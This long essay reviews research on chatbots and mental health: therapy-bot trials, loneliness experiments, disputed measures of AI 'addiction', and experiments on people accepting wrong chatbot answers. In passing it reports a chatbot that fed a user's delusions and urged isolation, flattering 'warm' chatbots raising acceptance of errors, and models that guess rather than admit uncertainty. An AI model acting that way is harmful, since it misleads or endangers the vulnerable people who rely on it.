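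Older trials also found benefits for depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. Depression fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In the first such trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks ended with less depression than students who received only information (*d* ≈ 0.44).

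Results for Woebot and Therabot may not apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Woebot followed decision trees, so it could not improvise a harmful answer as a language model can. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies compare the two types directly. Therabot does use generative AI, but its developers trained it on material they wrote from established therapeutic practice, and staff reviewed conversations and were ready to step in. People who use a general assistant have no clinician monitoring their conversations. Even with Therabot's safeguards, Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

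Kuta and colleagues made the comparison directly in a pilot trial with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, they asked one group to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, and a second to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group used neither. The table shows each chatbot group's change relative to the third group, as *d*.

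| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the result in the first row is statistically significant. It suggests that a general assistant can do some good, at least when people use it on a schedule and for a purpose. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy chatbot, because with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of roughly half a standard deviation or more. The comparison of ChatGPT with no chatbot was exploratory, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions.

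### What users say on Reddit

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) examines how people use chatbots outside research settings. It used language models to find and label 5,126 Reddit posts about AI for emotional support or therapy, drawn from 47 mental health communities. Drexel University's announcement of the study, *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, says that most users see these tools as supplements to human therapy. If so, the worry about chatbots replacing professionals would be largely misplaced.

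The paper's own counts do not support the claim about "most users". Only 1,280 posts, a quarter of the total, compared AI with therapy. Of these, 639 rated AI worse than therapy, 478 complementary and 163 better. An appendix gives different figures, with about one post in six making a comparison and most of those calling AI complementary. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, but in both, few posts described AI as better than therapy and most made no comparison. The model's labels for this item also scored only 0.64 against human labels on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

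The posts are more informative about which uses go well. Users were more often positive about help with organisation, recovery or understanding themselves, and more often negative about companionship and repeated requests for reassurance. Overall, 31% of posts described good results and 19% bad ones, while about half mentioned a risk or limitation. These shares are not success rates, because people with a striking story are more likely to post. The same caution applies to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which found stories of positive personal impact in 20% of posts about therapy, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

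### Loneliness after fifteen minutes and after two weeks

Companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner, have some experimental support as a short-term remedy for loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot or a human stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. Another group talked to a chatbot they believed was a person. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions relieved loneliness more than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant, and about as much as a human stranger. De Freitas later advised Flourish.

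The advantage did not last in a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia. Researchers asked 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison may have favoured the human partners, because the students had first met briefly in person and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a month-long French experiment, loneliness rose among people assigned to chat with a bot, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to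 a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

First-semester students are surrounded by potential friends, so studying them is a hard test of the claim that chatbots help isolated people. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". Without a comparison group, though, the fall in loneliness could have other causes, such as the attention participants received by joining a programme.

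### What "better than nothing" leaves open

In randomised trials, some chatbots improved mood or reduced depression over three to eight weeks, compared with a waiting list or no chatbot. But the trials do little to test whether people with no other support benefit more than people who have it, which would require enrolling both groups and comparing them. The claims that chatbots work by sparing people shame or by being available when nobody else is, and that people use them alongside therapy, rest on users' own reports.

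A waiting list is also an imperfect stand-in for having no help. People who expect to receive an app in six weeks may put off looking for anything else, which would make the app look better than it is. Outside trials, some users do have other support. In Ueda-Ballmer's study, 28% of those who had previously seen a counsellor said they relied less on professionals after they began discussing their mental health with AI. Support can also sometimes be provided to people who lack it. The Canadian trial suggests that a university could help lonely students at very little cost by pairing them up to text each other.

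For some people, a chatbot can also be worse than no support. One of the Reddit posts came from a person whose chatbot fed their delusions during psychotic episodes and told them to isolate themselves. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment from their trial, partly to protect them, so their results provide little evidence about such users.

Short-term relief can make people more or less likely to seek help. Someone who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot at night might book an appointment the next morning, or might feel well enough to put it off for another year. Both would count as successes in a trial that measures only symptoms at eight weeks.

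## The case that harm has not been shown

Sceptics accept that chatbots may harm some users, but think nobody has yet shown it. Most of the alarming findings are correlations, self-reports, or effects measured in a single session. In earlier alarms about new media, the apparent harms also often shrank once researchers used better methods. Some of those raising the alarm concede part of this, and BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (2025) quotes their call for studies "to characterise the prevalence and nature of risks".

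Recent reviews support the sceptics on the quality of the evidence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 publications on dependence on chatbots and related subjects. Of these, 22 reported findings about users rather than proposing theories or new questionnaires. Yan graded how well each of the 22 could support conclusions about cause and effect, and put 16 in the lower grade, six in the moderate grade and none in the high grade. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, and excluded preprints, the form in which some of the randomised trials first appeared.

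*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles, but 32 of them were general discussions with no new data. Others tested how chatbots respond to written descriptions of patients, which shows that a chatbot can give bad advice but not how that advice affects the people who receive it.

### Lonely people may choose chatbots

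Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 40% of them use chatbots heavily, perhaps because they have fewer people to talk to, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that heavy use has no effect on loneliness.

| | Heavy users | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lonely** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Not lonely** | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| **Total** | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Half of the heavy users are lonely, compared with about 14% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 6. The whole difference arose because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users, which is both selection and reverse causation. A journalist could still truthfully report that heavy users are three and a half times as likely to be lonely, and many readers would wrongly conclude that chatbots isolate people.

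Selection can even hide a benefit. If heavy use had ended loneliness for 16 of the 80 lonely heavy users, 40% of heavy users would still be lonely, and chatbots would still look harmful.

Selection can also affect the results of a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The type of chatbot and conversation that people were assigned had no significant effect on loneliness, but people who used the chatbot more were lonelier. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, points out that participants chose how much to use it, so the link doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier.

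Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring loneliness before people start using chatbots and comparing those who began equally lonely. This would remove the gap in the imaginary town, but real questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly, so some of the gap would usually remain. Following people over time also helps. The Robo Rhythms blog post *Loneliness Studies Blame AI Companions for the Wrong Thing* describes a 12-month study of 2,149 people in which lonelier people used chatbots more four months later, and heavier use then predicted more emotional isolation. If that summary is accurate, causation may run both ways, although slowly worsening depression could produce the same sequence.

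Not all the correlations point towards harm. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale. The gap was about 1.6 points among people with fewer friends and relatives to call on, and 0.7 among those with more. However, users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

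The researchers questioned everybody only once, so their findings cannot show whether chatbots help people, as the gap between users and non-users might suggest, or harm them, as the link with dependence might. People who found a chatbot no comfort may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look better off.

### What would count as addiction or attachment

Some surveys report very high rates of chatbot addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) cites one in which 32.7% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed "addictive patterns". Neither of the two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis recognises chatbot addiction as a disorder, and researchers use at least seven different questionnaires to measure it.

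Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, found at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction and object that all of them were modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which means trouble with ordinary life such as work or study. They conclude that research on chatbots has not provided this evidence.

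A translator who uses ChatGPT for six hours a day, often thinks about how to use it better and gets irritable when it is down could appear to show preoccupation and withdrawal on a scale adapted from drug use. But if the translator meets every deadline and stops work at six, there is no functional impairment and little sign of lost control. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) describes research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of emotional attachment, but many people would say they feel incomplete without their phone.

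Circular definitions are another problem. If a questionnaire counts neglected work as part of dependence, its dependence scores will correlate with neglected work partly by definition. Lakhan therefore recommends separate measures of attachment, the ability to pause or adjust use, and later consequences.

Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. People seek closeness to an attachment figure, turn to that figure for comfort when distressed, and suffer when separated from it. The figure also serves as a secure base, as when a toddler explores a playground because a parent is sitting on the bench. Lakhan considers the evidence that chatbots serve as a secure base tentative. De Freitas, whose experiments on companion chatbots found short-term relief from loneliness, thinks the concept applies. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a study in which Replika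 users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The Replika users had chosen a companion app, however, and feeling close to it does not establish that it works as a secure base.

The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (2026) found that existing evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

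This objection is stronger against the word "addiction" than against the claim of harm, because a person can be worse off without having a recognised disorder. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on one idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to drop love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. One case can't show how common this is or that ChatGPT was the original cause, but the man's distress and impairment needed treatment whatever the diagnosis.

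### Alarms about earlier media

Sceptics base their historical argument on research into earlier technologies. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben observes that people have had similar worries about novels, radio and smartphones. She describes a cycle in which a worried public and its politicians turn to psychologists for answers. The psychologists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they start almost from scratch each time, and useful policy arrives late.

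Orben also re-analysed data from prominent studies of social media. "We're all talking about correlations — and they're very, very small," she told the online magazine Future. Furze recounts in *AI and the Techlash* that another psychologist, Candice Odgers, wrote a review for *Nature* in which she found no scientific support for the idea that digital technology has changed how children's brains work and made mental illness widespread among them. Even so, Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025.

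American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues fear that alarm about chatbots will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

The history is a reason to distrust early correlations, but it is weak evidence about chatbots themselves. Some worries about new habits had substance. Both diagnostic manuals now include gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's also includes gaming disorder. Unlike a novel or a radio programme, a chatbot can also tell a user that their particular suspicion about their neighbour is correct. And Orben argues that research is too slow to guide policy, so her work gives little support to simply waiting.

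### Weaknesses in the studies themselves

Participants may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They asked participants three times whether the activity was harming or helping their relationships with family and friends. Anyone in the Replika group could have worked out what the researchers were interested in. Someone who had read about isolated chatbot users might then notice signs of isolation, while someone who enjoyed the conversations might play them down.

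The choice of comparison also limits what a study can show. Yazan and colleagues, for example, found that people agreed with more of a warm chatbot's errors than a neutral one's. That can help developers decide how a chatbot should talk. But the realistic alternative to a warm chatbot is often a web search, a friend who also takes the person's side, or nobody, and an experiment with two chatbots can't show whether people would do better with any of those.

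When participants drop out of a study, their absence can create or hide a trend. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which the share dependent on AI rose from 17.14% to 24.19% over a semester, while the number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843. Those percentages correspond to about 867 dependent adolescents at the start and 930 at the end. On the extreme assumption that none of the 1,214 adolescents who dropped out was dependent by then, the share in the original group would have risen only to about 18.4%. But dependent adolescents may have been the most likely to drop out, in which case the real increase was larger than reported.

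Many experiments also measure what people say they will do. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked participants whether they would return to a flattering chatbot. Saying yes takes no effort, so researchers would need to record whether participants came back a week later, when they had other things to do.

Finally, the models change faster than researchers can publish. By OpenAI's own grading, GPT-5's answers in difficult mental health conversations improved greatly between August and October 2025. A study of the earlier version would have been out of date before it reached a journal. But newer models aren't necessarily safer. Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses suggesting that the October update still carried risks.

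These weaknesses also affect the evidence for benefits. Anyone who dismisses self-reported harm because of them should be equally cautious about self-reported improvement, such as that in the Flourish trial.

### What randomised trials and large numbers can answer

Those who worry about chatbots can reply that there are now randomised trials lasting weeks rather than a single session. These trials deal with selection and reverse causation because they assign chatbot use at random. A trial with a non-AI comparison, like Guingrich and Graziano's, also avoids using an unusually neutral chatbot as the baseline. Trials do less to address guessing, self-report, dropout and outdated models.

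The results so far give the sceptics some support. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with 183 people in two groups, a simple comparison had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. By contrast, loneliness rose among chatbot users in the month-long French experiment.

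Guingrich and Graziano still see possible cause for concern, because people who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. But the researchers did not assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, so selection could again explain the link. The measure of impact also counted a rating three points towards "harmful" the same as one three points towards "helpful", so a greater impact could have been a good one.

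The other reply is that small average effects can matter when so many people use chatbots. Vasiliu puts the number of users at more than 987 million. Suppose the loneliest 10% of people count as severely lonely, and chatbots make every user lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect researchers conventionally call small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the severely lonely share would rise to about 10.9%, which is about nine million more people among a billion users. A trial would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

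Multiplying a small effect by a billion users answers the objection that it is too small to matter, but only if the effect exists. A slight bias in a survey can easily produce a difference of 0.05 standard deviations where there is no real effect. The same multiplication would make a tiny benefit look enormous.

Rare, severe harm is even harder to detect in a trial. If chatbots triggered delusions in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave a chatbot to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no cases. Among 987 million users, there would be nearly 100,000 cases. To detect such harm, researchers would need health records from very large populations, much as regulators monitor medicines for side effects after they go on sale.

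## Do people follow chatbot advice when it is wrong?

Over-reliance is common enough to measure in short experiments, unlike delusions, which are rare. Researchers make a chatbot give some wrong answers and count how many of them people accept, which is often more than half. It is harder to tell whether this leaves people worse off overall, because the same readiness to accept answers helps them when the chatbot is right.

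### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They ran three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in all.

Participants worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of the same type, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. The right answer is 50 cents, but many people say $1, which would make the notebook $11 and the total $12.

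In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. This second group opened it on just over half of the problems and, when they did, followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Problems answered correctly |
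|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The last two rows understate the chatbot's influence on people who used it, because they include problems on which people ignored it. In the second experiment, people who opened the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit got 80.0% of problems right when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

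The harm was smaller than the 79.8% figure suggests. When the chatbot was wrong, people opened it and followed its advice on about 42% of problems, but their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. So in roughly two-thirds of those cases, they would probably have got the problem wrong anyway, often by choosing the same tempting answer. Researchers disagree about whether to count these cases as over-reliance.

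Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were false. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it did not fall detectably as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every problem and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

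In the first experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had odds about three-quarters lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often and did better when it was wrong. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to distrust AI would protect them, and distrust would also make them miss some right answers.

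### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem they had to solve alone, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that hurried people were worse at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy was lower in all three cases, but correct advice from the chatbot made up for much of the loss.

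In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3%, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

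Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, but other experiments suggest that feedback matters a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and became warier only after seeing it fail.

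These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake, because the chatbot was instructed to defend its answer for several minutes. The questions were also hard. When Jones and colleagues tested them on students, average accuracy was 47% with two options to choose from, which is no better than guessing.

In ordinary life, too, people find out much sooner about some wrong answers than others. Someone who asks a chatbot why a line of code fails will know within a minute whether the answer was right, while someone who asks how to invest a pension may not find out for 20 years. If people learn to distrust a chatbot mainly by seeing it fail, they will be worst at judging its answers to questions like the one about the pension.

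### The break-even point

Supporters of chatbots can fairly point out that a tool can mislead people sometimes and still help them overall. Shaw and Nave's figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be for that to happen. If it is right with probability *p*, people with access to it will average 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent correct. Setting this equal to the 45.8% that people achieve alone gives

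*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

Access therefore helped on average if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. This break-even point is a rough estimate, ranging from 28% to 45% across the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of people working alone. In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it averaged about 51% accuracy, five percentage points higher than people without it.

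The third experiment gives two more estimates:

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback helped people catch more errors, but improved their unaided performance even more, so the chatbot had to be more accurate to be useful. Today's leading models answer puzzles like these correctly almost every time, far above all three thresholds.

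The average hides differences between people, among other things. Someone who accepts every answer is as accurate as the chatbot. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, accepting every answer makes a novice who would be right half the time more accurate, but makes a specialist who would be right 95% of the time less accurate.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error that the chatbot causes does ten times as much harm as an extra correct answer does good, as might happen with drug doses, the break-even point rises from 36% to 85%. If the harm is 100 times as great, it rises to about 98%.

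A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answer to a particular question is correct. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time might be right on nearly every grammar question but only a third of questions about a small town's parking rules, and its answers may sound equally confident on both.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

The break-even calculation leaves out people who would have admitted that they did not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied such people in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used almost always gave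 wrong answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3% respectively. In another experiment, people with access to AI were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it, yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6.

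The researchers also tested payment without feedback. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With a reminder before every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same terms. Payment alone helped a little, which further suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

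In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results. Without payment, 1% of responses were "I don't know" when the AI's answer appeared, compared with 35% when it did not.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would fail, so their accuracy figures don't measure whether AI helps overall. They do show a downside that a test with only right and wrong answers would miss. Someone who is 76% confident in a wrong answer has little reason to look further, unlike someone who says "I don't know".

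### Following personal advice outside the laboratory

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice about people's own lives, where the stakes can be higher than in puzzles or film trivia. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They randomly assigned 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to one of nine 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Eight were about a problem with the person's health, career or relationships, and the ninth was about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed any advice.

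Of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also gave advice in conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of the people in those conversations said they had followed it. In half of the problem conversations, the model had the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers, which raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing the model to be more cautious or to give more concrete suggestions made no detectable difference.

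People were not clearly more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main advice was. People followed more than 60% of the advice it rated as high or very high stakes. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate of any group. The researchers did not assign stakes at random, so people with serious problems may have received different advice or had more reason to act.

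The trial does not show that people follow bad advice, because there was very little of it. A filter blocked replies that looked harmful, and when the team reviewed these by hand, they found that only 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. Following the rest of the advice may have been reasonable. The trial does provide evidence that people act on chatbot advice after a single conversation, so a model that gave worse advice could do real damage. But this evidence is self-reported. "Following advice" could mean changing jobs or going for one walk, and some people may have said yes because it seemed the right answer.

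The advice also did not make people measurably happier. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about a hobby, but the two groups were level by the follow-up. Personalised advice left people slightly better off than advice without personal details, but no better off than the hobby group. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, 6–8% of people got noticeably worse, whichever conversation they had.

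This result gives no sign that one session of advice harms or benefits ordinary people. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, or than asking a friend. General well-being is also a crude measure of the effects of advice. A person who follows a good suggestion about asking for a pay rise may be better off without being any happier three weeks later.

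### Warmth, checking and tailored explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether people accept fewer errors from a chatbot that is less pleasant or seems to know them less well. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm chatbot, which used emojis and praised each question, roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked the answers.

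The experiment also tested whether being able to look things up protects people from chatbot errors. Every question had a web search button beneath the chatbot's answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether they checked, so checking was more a habit than a response to signs of error. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

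People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, although those who tended to consult other AI tools were. Checking websites may have helped little partly because the researchers had looked for questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the answer is 2000 (Estonia) or 2009 (France), depending on what counts as recognition. A quick search would probably help more on a question with a clear official answer, such as a visa rule.

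How people work with a chatbot's answer may matter as much as whether they look it up. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who carried over more of the planted errors tended to skip the task description and paste in whole sections of the chatbot's text, while those who carried over fewer read the task first and edited what they pasted. Careless participants might have made more mistakes with any source, so these habits may be a warning sign, but they haven't been shown to cause the errors.

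Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, combined warmth with explanations tailored to the user's job, studies or hobbies. They told 407 people about an invented city that faced flooding. Experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, and participants decided whether to approve it. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It made the same points to everyone, but the study varied whether it was warm and whether it used comparisons from the person's background.

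Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed this share, but both affected how far people's confidence in the experts fell. Contrary to what many would expect, the plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring weakened this effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale, while adding both brought it back close to that of the plain assistant.

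The null result on decisions is compatible with the four-point effect of personalisation in the UK trial, since a study with about 100 people per version could not detect a difference that small. But it does count against the idea that people defer mainly because of an assistant's tailored, friendly manner. The scenario had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not an error. Every participant heard the arguments from the assistant, so the study cannot show whether the same arguments would have worked as well from a person or on a printed page.

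### Rejecting good advice

People also reject AI advice when it is right. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials. People rejected about 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they were only weakly able to tell the two apart. Because right advice was three times as common, their rejections introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. By these figures, people made the right decision about 64% of the time, but would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

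Suspicion had a similar downside in the fact-checking experiment. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. One of them concluded that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although half of the answers were correct by design. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people did not open the chatbot on almost half of the problems, so they missed right answers it could have given them.

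Over-reliance is harder to fix because people also reject correct advice. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may lead them to reject more advice, right or wrong, and a more impressive display can lead them to accept more of both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people shown the plainest version of the advice followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest version, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The richer display made people agree with the AI more often but did not change how well they told correct advice from wrong. The combination of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is one of the few changes that led people both to follow more correct advice and to reject more wrong advice.

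### As models become more accurate

Several of these experiments needed planted errors because good models no longer make enough mistakes of their own. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write harder ones. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all stronger than the model in the experiments, the answers were often right. All three still got the hardest question wrong, which was about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

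When a chatbot makes fewer errors, people also get less practice in noticing them. Someone who asks 20 questions a week gets about four wrong answers a week from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, they get one about every five weeks, and may not recognise it. If people become wary only after seeing a chatbot fail, as Jones and colleagues found, they will rarely become wary of a very accurate one. This is a separate issue from whether people lose the skill they need to catch errors.

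Complacency can undo only part of the gain from more accurate chatbots, though. If a chatbot makes 20 errors in 100 answers and its user accepts 60% of those errors, the user ends up with 12 false answers. If the error rate falls to two in 100 and the user stops checking altogether, the user ends up with only two. Better models would leave people worse off only if users asked far more questions, trusted the chatbot with far more serious ones, or met much more damaging errors. All three are plausible, especially the second, because people have good reason to take bigger problems to a chatbot that has been right for months.

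The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The questions that chatbots still got wrong in the fact-checking experiment involved conflicting sources or a detail in the wording that was easy to miss, and both can mislead people too.

How often users are misled depends heavily on how a model responds when it lacks the answer. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other ten, one responds "I don't know" to eight and guesses wrongly on two, while the other guesses wrongly on all ten. A user who accepts every answer picks up two false beliefs from the first model and ten from the second, although both gave the same number of correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty, and their experiments suggest that this makes users more reluctant to admit it too.

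### What would settle the question

Laboratory evidence establishes that people often accept a chatbot's errors when they get no feedback. It cannot show how often this happens when people ask a current model their own questions, or how much harm it does them. To measure both, researchers could follow several thousand people for some months as they used their usual chatbot. With the participants' consent, experts would check a random sample of the answers, and researchers would then find out what each person had done about the wrong ones and what harm had resulted.

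Such a study would have to be large because errors are now rare. If 2% of answers are wrong and the experts check 50 answers per participant, they will find about one error per participant. The study would need roughly 1,000 participants to estimate, within three percentage points, the share of errors that people act on, and several times as many to look separately at health, money and legal questions.

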